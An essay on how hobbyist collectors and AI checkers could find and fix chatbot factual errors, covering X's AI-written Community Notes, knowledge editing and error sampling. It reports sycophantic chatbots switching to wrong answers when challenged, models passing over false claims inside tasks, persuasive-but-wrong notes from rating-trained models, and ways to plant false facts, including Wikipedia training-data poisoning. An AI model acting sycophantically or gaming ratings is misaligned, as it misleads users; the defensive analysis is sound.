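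People might also plant errors to claim the bounty for finding them. A commenter on Gelman's blog asked whether a scientist could make a deliberate mistake, tip off a friend and split the money. ERROR's organisers thought this unlikely, because the paper would first have to become influential, and authors may not nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. The bounty, a few thousand francs, would also be small compared with the loss of an important paper.

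If a scheme pays for error reports, people could easily plant errors in a chatbot and then report them. Someone could post a few false listings for an obscure camera, wait for a chatbot with web search to repeat them, and claim the reward. A user could also lead a chatbot into a mistake with a misleading question. To prevent this, the scheme could pay people only for checking claims that its organizers had picked, and not for unsolicited reports.

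Money can also reduce people's willingness to help. Gallus cites Gneezy and Rustichini, who found that a small payment often produces less effort than no payment. A collector might gladly spend an hour helping a stranger identify a camera for free, but be insulted by an offer of 50 cents.

The size of the payment matters less when everyone understands it as an honour. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades sent a cheque for $2.56 to the first person to find each error in his books, and many recipients frame theirs instead of cashing it. Ruben Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, offers a bounty for errors in his own research papers, and his *Bug Bounty Program* caps some payouts at one beer. Both offers come from a named person who is grateful for the correction, which an AI company would find harder to imitate.

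### Whether hobbyists would work for an AI company

iNaturalist's experience in 2025 suggests that many hobbyists would object. Users who objected to its grant from Google complained about the energy that generative AI consumes, the errors it might introduce and the use of volunteers' unpaid work, and some threatened to leave. They were not against AI in general, since most had used iNaturalist's image model for years. That model learns from their identifications too, but it serves the site they belong to. Text written by a Google model looked to some of them like a gift to Google.

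Still, some of the users who threatened to leave may have stayed, and there is no public count of how many left. The most vocal users also may not have been typical. But losing even twenty of the most active identifiers could matter more than losing thousands of casual users.

In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free, with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back to a similar extent, and post quality, judged by readers' votes, did not change noticeably.

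The most likely explanation is that people took their questions to ChatGPT, which left fewer for the volunteers to answer. The same may have happened on X, where engagement with Community Notes fell after the company introduced Grok, according to research that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite. Neither decline shows that volunteers refused to help an AI company. There is better evidence of refusal from May 2024, when some Stack Overflow users deleted or defaced their best answers to protest the site's agreement to supply its content to OpenAI. The site suspended them.

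The decline is still a serious problem for anyone hoping to use hobbyists' knowledge. If camera owners ask a chatbot instead of a collectors' forum, the forum's members have fewer occasions to write down what they know. The chatbot then has less new material to draw on about the subjects where it is weakest.

### Paying or crediting them

One argument for paying collectors is fairness. AI companies sell the answers, so they should not expect collectors to improve the product for free. Payment can also get people to check dull or difficult claims that no one would check for pleasure, and can make it reasonable to expect a reply within a day. Humanity's Last Exam shows that experts will take part in an AI company's project for a prize and credit by name, at least when the work is interesting and brief.

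The argument against paying for error reports is that the people who respond to money don't necessarily know the subject. In software, raising a bug bounty by 10% brings in only about 1% to 2% more valid reports, which suggests that skilled finders care mostly about other things. If the subject were a particular camera, a generous reward would probably attract many more people who had never held it than collectors who had, and the scheme would need more judges to tell them apart.

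Public credit costs less than paying hobbyists and fits better with their reasons for helping one another. But it can lead them to compete for points, and some collectors don't want others to know what they keep at home. It also doesn't resolve the complaint about unpaid work.

It seems best for the developer to pay collectors a modest flat fee for each check it requests, whether the chatbot turns out to be right or wrong. This removes the reason to invent errors and pays for the hours spent confirming correct answers. Anyone who found the money awkward could give it to their club. The developer should also publish the confirmed corrections where the club, Wikipedia and rival companies can use them, because collectors are more likely to help if their work goes into a public reference.

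## Dividing the work between AI checkers and volunteers

Paying collectors to check a chatbot's answers makes sense only if they catch errors that a second AI would miss. They may no longer catch such errors in facts that anyone can look up. In late 2025 *The Signpost*, a newspaper written by and for Wikipedia's editors, published an experiment in which ChatGPT looked for mistakes in 31 featured articles, which Wikipedia's volunteers have reviewed and given their highest rating. An experienced editor judged at least one of the reported errors to be real in 28 of the articles. Careful reviewers had presumably missed most of these errors.

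The editor still had to confirm each error. The figure of 28 counts articles with at least one correct suggestion, so it does not show how many false alarms the editor had to reject. English Wikipedia now discourages adding chatbot text to articles, but an editor can use a chatbot this way without doing so.

Even a good checker can raise many false alarms, because most of the claims it checks are true. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and an AI checker flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and about 48 true ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. A collector who looked only at flagged claims would find an error in nearly half of them, compared with one in twenty without the checker. But the collector would never see the ten false claims that the checker missed, which are probably the most plausible ones.

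Some flags are wrong, and others are too trivial to matter. In February 2026, a programmer who posts on the forum LessWrong as lc released OpenErrata, a browser extension that uses an OpenAI model to investigate web articles and underline factual errors. It flagged the words "almost one year" because only about eight months had passed, and a reader called the correction borderline pedantry. When lc asked another writer whether one of the tool's corrections was right, the writer said it was not. A critic complained that such a question wastes an author's time, because ignoring it looks like dodging valid criticism. These are anecdotes, and other users found the tool useful, but they show that the burden of a false alarm can fall on the author.

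### How AI checkers overtook crowd workers

In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, a program that splits a long answer into single facts, searches Google for each one and uses a language model to check whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE's ratings matched those of crowd workers 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers. The study did not show how SAFE would compare with enthusiasts.

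Other researchers soon used SAFE as a standard test. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search and compared the two versions. Their counts correlated at 0.93 for supported facts but only 0.82 for unsupported ones. The choice of sources therefore seems to matter more for finding errors than for confirming what is true.

By 2026 researchers had begun to doubt the human answer keys. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests AI checkers on claims from long AI-written research reports, found that specialists were unreliable at labelling those claims. Its answer key is therefore provisional. A person or an AI can challenge any label, and the label changes if the challenger has stronger evidence. This approach would suit a hobby whose standard guide is sometimes wrong.

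Finding a flaw in an expert-level argument is harder than looking up a fact. Recchia and colleagues tested whether five models from 2024 and early 2025 could pick out flawed arguments on medicine, law, Lojban and other subjects, and identify the flaws. On difficult medical questions, almost all the models did better than a single clinician, who judged only 58% of the arguments correctly. On Lojban, all five did much worse than an expert from the language's community, who judged 92% of the sentences correctly and identified the error in 87% of the flawed ones.

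Newer models may have closed that gap. Lojban also has a formal grammar and a program that tests whether a sentence follows it. Access to that program would give an AI checker a big advantage that it wouldn't have with lens mounts, for which no such program exists.

The same tests showed that a model can detect a flawed argument without identifying the flaw. GPT-4o was close to the best models at spotting flawed answers in medicine, mathematics and science, but much worse at identifying the error. A checker like that might correctly reject the screw mount and then suggest another wrong one.

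### AI drafts and human votes on X

The largest trial of dividing this work is on X, where AI programs have been able to write Community Notes since September 2025. Only people can rate the notes, and the usual rule of agreement between opposing sides still decides which ones appear. nathanpmyoung, in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes how one early bot worked:

1. Contributors request a note on a post, and X sends the bot some of the posts that get enough requests.
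2. Perplexity, a language model that searches the web, finds relevant articles and summarises them with citations.
3. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, decides whether the post needs a note and drafts one.
4. The bot opens the page that the draft cites, and Claude checks that the text supports the note.
5. Claude filters out drafts that respond to sarcasm, that say something did not happen, or that mostly agree with the post.
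6. X shows some of the remaining drafts to human raters, who decide whether the public will see them.

The bot has a filter against saying that something did not happen because it often denied events after seeing only a few search results. For the same reason, its instructions forbid it to mention a lack of evidence unless a source does. An AI that checks claims about old cameras would need the same restrictions.

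Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argue for leaving the decision to people. They say that public trust in a note depends much more on who evaluated it than on who wrote it, so AI can add speed and volume without making the system less legitimate. Several of them work on Community Notes at X and have a stake in the arrangement, but they acknowledge that volunteers may lose interest if AI writes most of the notes, and that too many drafts may overwhelm the people who rate them.

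Li and colleagues' most serious worry is that a model trained to get good ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. They still propose training models on raters' feedback, with safeguards against bland, uniform notes. X has since trained a version of its Grok model on what people found helpful. On a widely discussed subject, some raters will know enough to catch a polished mistake. But a wrong note about a lens mount could be clear, neutral and well sourced, and most raters could judge only those qualities.

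Li and colleagues suggest helping raters, for example by having one AI attack a note and another defend it. They also expect human writers to keep an advantage on breaking news and niche topics, but offer no measurements to support this.

### How well the AI notes have done

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by the American think tank R Street, covers September 2025 to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, about 7% of the total.

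| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share displayed, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings spent for each displayed note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| "Not helpful" ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% |

Raters' time is the scarcest resource in the system, so the difference between 304 and 908 ratings is the most important result. Part of the difference comes from what the two groups write about. AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged as needing a note. They also cannot write notes that defend a post as accurate, which make up about 18% of human notes and which X does not display. Leaving those notes out raises the human display rate to about 11%, still well below the AI writers' 18%.

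Raters criticised AI notes for bias or speculation less often than human-written notes. Their main complaint about the AI notes was that they were unnecessary. For example, one correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours reading AI notes that they then marked as not needed.

AI notes did less well in a field test. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later, because X made a post available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

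Li and Bakker nevertheless found that, among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18. The advantage was large for posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest that their AI writer does best where authoritative sources exist. Both studies measured only whether people found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were true.

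AI now writes about half of the Community Notes shown on X. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes but used only 22% of the ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Community Writer uses fewer ratings partly because it deletes drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

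The Community Writer also saves volunteers' time by skipping posts that are unlikely to get a displayed note, including many that too few people will see. This is sensible because a note needs about ten ratings to qualify, but it means the system avoids subjects with small audiences, where enthusiasts would be most useful.

People still write notes on posts that the AI writers miss. Among posts that displayed a note in June, 30% had no AI-written note, while 42% had only AI-written ones. Some of the 30% never reached the AI writers, because even the largest set of posts that X offers them left out about a quarter of those on which human notes succeeded. The split therefore depends on which posts X offers the AI writers as well as on differences in knowledge between people and AI.

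### Wrong drafts

A bad note can spread even if human raters never approve it. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of that month's large "No Kings" protest in Boston, and an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), raters never approved the note, and only some users could see it. Screenshots spread anyway, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the note but later deleted it. The bot eventually posted a correction of its own note.

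*An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the account published 1,143 notes between the start of September and mid-November, more than any other contributor. Raters did stop other mistakes, including an AI note that placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". The note apparently did not account for his second term.

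A scheme for hobbyists could lower this risk by sending raters a question, such as "Which mount does this camera take?", instead of a draft verdict. A screenshot of that question is harmless, but a screenshot of a draft saying "This camera takes a screw mount, contrary to the seller's listing" could lead an honest seller to lose a sale.

X has also tried asking people to improve an AI's draft. In its Collaborative Notes feature, which began in February 2026, Grok writes a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all such notes on 10,600 posts. Scores generally rose as the notes went through more versions. Suggestions that disputed the draft's main claim led to some of the largest improvements, although this finding rests on only 285 revisions.

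This is close to what a collector would do on seeing a chatbot's answer, but only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of those by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters, too few for a verdict in most cases. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each revision needed mostly new raters. De and colleagues recommend carrying ratings forward and notifying earlier raters. In a club of thirty, an organiser could ask the collector who objected whether the new version is right.

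Almost half of the suggestions had neither a link nor a checkable claim, and about 5% objected to any use of AI. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a draft's sources but only 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. A form with the question "How do you know?" would probably get more useful information from collectors than an empty box.

### Letting AI judge the volunteers

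If raters are scarce, AI could do the rating too, though a study of Weibo, a Chinese social network, gives some reason for caution. Weibo lets users submit corrections, called annotations, and the company decides which to display. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI ratings of these annotations on a scale from one to five, for evidence, objectivity and three other qualities.

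Four models from different companies all rated the annotations lower than people did, especially on evidence and objectivity. GPT-6 Astra's scores were up to 1.7 points lower than people's for evidence and 1.6 for objectivity. A developer could correct for consistently low scores by lowering the pass mark, but that wouldn't make the models agree with people about which annotations were better. The correlations between the models' ratings and people's were only about 0.2 to 0.25.

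The human ratings are not necessarily correct, and the models may have been right to apply a stricter standard of evidence. Scores from smaller models trained specifically for the task correlated no better with the human ratings, so some of the disagreement may come from noise in those ratings. The study still gives reason for caution about using AI to screen collectors' reports. A true report based on one person's memory of a camera would probably score badly, and a second model from another company might well give it a low score too.

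### What AI checkers cannot look up

The case for asking hobbyists is strongest when no AI checker can find the fact. *DeepFact* acknowledges that its checkers work like expert literature reviewers, who can compare a claim with published work but cannot run an experiment when the literature has no answer or contradicts itself. An AI checker also cannot take the lens off a camera in someone's cupboard, and if the maker's catalogue exists only on paper, someone who owns a copy has to look in it.

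When an AI checker finds no evidence about a claim, it may judge the claim by what is usual. In the discussion of OpenErrata, one commenter recalled ChatGPT saying that an operation was "probably not" possible, though the commenter had already had it. A collector who reports an unusual bayonet could get the same reply.

All the published sources may also be wrong. Checking each draft against the page it cites, as the early bot on X did, cannot catch a mistake that sellers have copied from one another, but a collector who has handled the camera does not depend on their listings. Another commenter on OpenErrata found that language models believe sources too easily when they check facts, and that an odd search result early on can mislead the whole investigation.

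Several AI checkers are a poor substitute for a collector who knows the subject, because they can make the same error. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and search much of the same web. Combining models from different developers did little to solve this problem in tests by Gorbett and colleagues, and the four models in the Weibo study all differed from the human raters in the same direction.

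Collectors are useful as a second check because their mistakes often have different causes from a model's. A collector may misremember which version of a camera had the bayonet, but is unlikely to have been misled by a seller's listing from last year, as a model might be. Several collectors can still make the same mistake if they all trust the same guide.

Given these differences, AI should do the checks that depend on published text, since it is faster and cheaper at them and probably more accurate than most volunteers. It can confirm that a cited page supports a claim, recognise the same claim in differently worded answers, and draft the correction. Collectors should check the claims for which the AI finds few sources, or only sources that seem to copy one another. They should also check a small random sample of the claims that every AI checker has passed, to catch errors that the checkers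 share.

AI checkers will be able to do more of the work as people put more material online. A scan of the maker's catalogue or a collector's labelled photograph of the bayonet would let any AI with a search tool answer the question about the mount.

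## How a confirmed correction changes what a model says

Suppose five collectors agree that an obscure camera has a bayonet lens mount, and one of them supplies a photograph. The chatbot will keep answering "screw mount" until someone acts on the correction. Someone could publish the fact on a public web page, or the developer could add it to a store of corrections that the chatbot consults. The developer could also edit the model's weights, train the model further, or add the question to a test for later models. These methods differ greatly in cost and speed, and most of them don't fix errors about other obscure cameras.

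### Changing what the chatbot reads

Publishing the correction on a public web page takes the least effort. A collector can post a labelled photograph on a club's website in ten minutes. Adding the fact to Wikipedia takes longer if nobody has published it elsewhere, because editors expect a source. Any chatbot that searches the web can use the page once its search tool has indexed it, which might take hours for a busy site and weeks for a small one.

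A chatbot that searches the web may still repeat "screw mount" from several sellers' listings despite the page with the correction, since even Full Fact's articles did not stop some chatbots from repeating false claims. When a chatbot answers without searching, the page has no effect until the developer trains a new model on it, and even then one page has little effect.

A store of corrections gives the developer more control. For each question, software looks for a matching entry and gives the model the confirmed fact along with the question. A new entry takes effect within minutes and is easy to delete, though the system uses a little extra computing on every question. It helps only that developer's users, and only when the software finds the match. Someone who asks about "my uncle's old camera" and uploads a blurred photograph may still get the wrong answer about its mount.

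The developer can also check an answer after the model has drafted it. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, describe a program that does this without retraining the model:

1. It splits the draft into single claims.
2. It searches for passages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It estimates the probability that each claim is true, giving more weight to reliable sources.
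4. A language model rewrites the draft, using the evidence against the false claims and leaving out those that the program could not verify.
5. The program checks the new draft, and repeats the process until enough of the claims have support or the draft stops improving.

In one example, the share of supported claims rose from 42% to 93%, though one false claim survived. A developer could enter the collectors' verdict in such a system as a highly reliable source, so that it outweighs a few listings.

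ChatGPT already has a store of this kind for each user. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) explains that people can see which saved memories shaped an answer and correct or delete them. A collector could save a note about the bayonet there, but it would only affect the collector's own chats, so the person who inherited the camera would still buy the wrong lens.

### Changing the model itself

Editing a model's weights is meant to change one fact and leave everything else alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a well-known method called ROME. It treats part of one layer of the model as a lookup table, in which the internal pattern for a subject retrieves facts about it. ROME calculates a small change to that layer's weights, so that the camera's name would retrieve "bayonet" instead of "screw mount". An edit takes seconds on a small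 model and applies to every user without a search. Only someone with access to the weights can make one, which for most commercial chatbots means the developer.

Editing one fact in a model often doesn't correct its answers about other facts that depend on it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested this with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). A model that has learnt that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also say that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother, but the editing methods did not consistently produce such changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. After an edit, the chatbot might therefore say that the camera has a bayonet mount but still recommend a Leica screw-mount lens.

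Making many edits can also damage the model. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited models one fact after another. The models slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, then deteriorated abruptly. One likely reason is that a model stores far more facts and patterns than it has separate places for, so they overlap. Badhe and colleagues explain that rare facts suffer most from this interference because they share neurons with common ones. Editing a fact about one camera could therefore disturb facts about another.

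These experiments used models much smaller than current chatbots, and newer methods do less damage. AlphaEdit, from 2024, limits each edit to changes that should leave a sample of the model's existing knowledge intact. Even so, weight editing looks like a poor way to handle thousands of corrections from hobbyists, since an external store can hold them all without changing the model.

Further training is the slower way to change the weights. The developer adds the question and its answer to a set of training examples, or rewards the model when it answers correctly. A training run is expensive and the developer has to test the result, so a correction about one lens mount would have to wait for the next release, perhaps for months. It would then reach all users of that model.

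Training a model on unfamiliar facts can make it less truthful about other facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that a model learnt new facts more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it learnt them, it made more errors on questions it could previously answer. The model may be learning to state things without a basis. If so, training on a long list of collectors' corrections could make a model give more false answers on other subjects.

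### Why one correction seldom fixes the next

A camera's lens mount is a nearly arbitrary fact. Knowing that one small maker used a bayonet mount barely helps predict what another used, so if a chatbot is wrong about the mounts of 160 obscure cameras, collectors have to find and correct each error separately. The corrections might even cause the model to overgeneralize that obscure cameras of the 1950s usually had bayonet mounts, and to start making mistakes about those with screw mounts.

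The right repair also depends on why the model was wrong. Calderon and colleagues suggest more pretraining text or a larger model when the model lacks the fact, and better post-training when it has stored the fact but fails to recall it. Improving recall could help with many facts at once, but it cannot supply a detail, such as a mount, that nobody wrote down.

Abstention generalises better, because a model can learn to recognise that it is unsure without learning the answer. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues sorted training questions by whether a model had answered them correctly, and taught it to express uncertainty about those it had got wrong. The model also learned to express uncertainty on kinds of question that were not in the training set. The hallucination rate fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, which also suggests that developers can reduce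 guessing across many subjects at once.

Collectors' corrections show the developer where the model was confident and wrong, which is useful even when the corrected fact has no use elsewhere. The training set would also need questions about obscure cameras that the model answers correctly, or the model might learn to refuse questions about cameras. Habits such as searching before answering questions about little-known makers, or asking the user to look at the lens mount, should also carry over to other questions.

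### Tests built from users' complaints

Adding the camera question to a test lets the developer see whether the next model repeats the mistake, but doesn't by itself change any answers. The test should also give credit for "I don't know", though Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests like this is not enough while the main ones still reward lucky guesses.

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had collected real-world data flagged as not factual, reviewed it, and created a factual version where possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test made from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, with identifying details removed. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. If a collector had flagged "screw mount" as wrong, a new model that answered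 "I don't know" would pass both checks.

OpenAI reports large improvements on such tests. GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on flagged conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on flagged conversations and on two other sets of prompts. OpenAI still used the test in its October 2026 *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

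These figures are weak evidence about niche subjects. In the August test, an AI grader with web access decided which claims were wrong. If the web contained only the sellers' listings, that grader would probably mark "screw mount" as correct and "bayonet" as an error. A developer could avoid this by giving the grader the collectors' verdict and photograph.

In its accounts of these tests, OpenAI does not say how many flags users send, whether a person confirms each one, whether anyone with specialist knowledge sees it, or whether the sender gets a reply. OpenAI says that its training data includes information users provide, but not whether it picks out factual corrections. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

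### Judging a whole field from 100 answers

OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because the test consists of cases where earlier models failed. To learn how often a chatbot is wrong about old cameras, someone has to check a random sample of its answers. A few specialists can do this for a whole field. If five collectors each check 20 answers, at ten minutes an answer, each spends a little over three hours.

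Suppose they find 8 wrong answers out of 100. The best estimate of the error rate is 8%, but another random 100 might have contained 5 errors or 12. The usual way to express this doubt is a 95% interval, which includes every true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result:

|0.08 − p| ≤ 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / 100 )

The square root is the typical amount by which the rate in a sample of 100 differs from the true rate, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 times that amount. Solving for *p* gives an interval from about 4% to 15%. The total number of answers hardly matters if it is much larger than 100, so the same three hours each would be enough for ten thousand answers about cameras or ten million.

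The interval is wide but may still be enough for a decision. The chatbot passes if the developer accepts error rates up to 20%, and fails if the limit is 3%. If it fails, the developer could make it abstain more often or send more of its camera questions to collectors. If the limit is 10%, the collectors have to check more answers. Checking four times as many would roughly halve the interval's width, so 32 errors in 400 answers would give an interval from about 6% to 11%. Even if the collectors found no errors in 100 answers, the true rate could still be about 3%.

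A sample of 100 questions is too small to show modest progress. If the next version of the chatbot got 4 wrong out of a new 100 instead of 8, the improvement could easily be luck. Each test also needs new questions, because a developer that has corrected the original 8 errors will do well on the old ones even if the chatbot is no more accurate on the rest of the subject.

A low average error rate can hide a high one on the subjects where enthusiasts are most needed. Suppose a tenth of camera questions concern obscure makers, and the chatbot gets 30% of those wrong and 3% of the others. Its overall error rate is 5.7%, which looks tolerable, and a random sample of 100 questions would include only about ten on obscure makers. The collectors would do better to sample those questions separately.

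The interval allows only for chance, not for answers that the collectors misjudge. If they miss a quarter of the errors, a measured rate of 8% means a true rate of nearly 11%. Having two collectors check some of the same answers would show how often they disagree, but not the mistakes they both make.

Volunteered reports cannot show how often a model is wrong, however many arrive. Eight reports might come from a field where 10 of 10,000 answers are wrong, or from one where 2,000 of 10,000 are. The developer knows how many people asked, but not how many of them could recognise a mistake or would report one. A chatbot that becomes popular with collectors could receive more reports even as its answers improve.

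Error rates in ordinary use can be quite different from those in flagged conversations. OpenAI published figures for GPT-5, released in 2025, based on ChatGPT's production traffic with web browsing on. The version that reasons before answering made at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. Those models are out of date, but users would learn much more from a similar figure for each hobby than from a count of complaints.

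### Mistaken and malicious corrections

Any method that lets a collector correct a chatbot also lets someone make it worse. In a single chat, the chatbot may agree with a user just because they challenged its answer. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three chatbots' answers to questions on mathematics and medicine. The chatbots changed to a right answer in about 44% of cases and to a wrong one in about 15%. Developers therefore should not count a chatbot's "You're right, I apologise" as confirmation of a report.

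A chatbot may also let a false statement pass when the user has asked for something else. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, presented once on their own and again inside routine tasks. A comparable task would be to write a sales listing for the camera, "which takes Leica screw lenses", and add no comments. Inside a task, GPT-5.1 let pass 90% of the claims it had corrected when they were presented alone. The equivalent figure was 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

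The researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, so a model would probably fail less often on a single request than these rates suggest. The tasks also discouraged unrequested comments, so a model that wrote only the listing was partly following instructions. Its output would still add a false listing to the web, where other chatbots could find it.

This failure may have a more general remedy than a missing fact does. Chen and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed much the same internal signs of surprise at a false claim whether or not it went on to correct the claim. They measured the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected false claims and when it did not, then added that difference to its internal states as it wrote. The correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%, and the method does not require knowing beforehand which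 claims are false.

Even when a model objects to a false statement, the user may still believe it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages by placing false statements inside requests for study materials or academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers, but 29.4% of all answers mixed objections with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first. An experiment with 300 people found that such ambiguous replies may leave a misconception in place. The models also objected less when the user attributed a false statement to a textbook rather than a friend. Someone who wanted to plant a false claim about a lens mount could exploit this by citing a nonexistent manual.

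Asking for a photograph of the mount or a scan of the page makes it harder to submit a false correction, but those can be faked too. A second collector should therefore confirm any correction that would affect many users or somebody's sales.

A delay before a correction takes effect gives others time to object. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows why this matters. Developers often train on copies of Wikipedia made at predictable times, so someone who inserts a falsehood just before a copy is made can get it into the training data, even if an editor removes it minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered about 6.5% of the articles this way. If 50 people a year ask about the camera, a two-week delay means only about two more wrong answers.

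Some bad corrections will get through anyway, and the routes differ most in how easily the developer can undo them. An editor can restore an old version of a web page, and the developer can delete an entry from its store in seconds. If each entry includes its source, the developer can also withdraw every correction that relied on a guide later found to be wrong. Removing one fact from a trained model is much harder, because its effect on the weights is mixed with the effects of everything else the model learnt. The safest approach is to keep a new correction in the store, publish the evidence for it, and train on it only after some months without a successful challenge.
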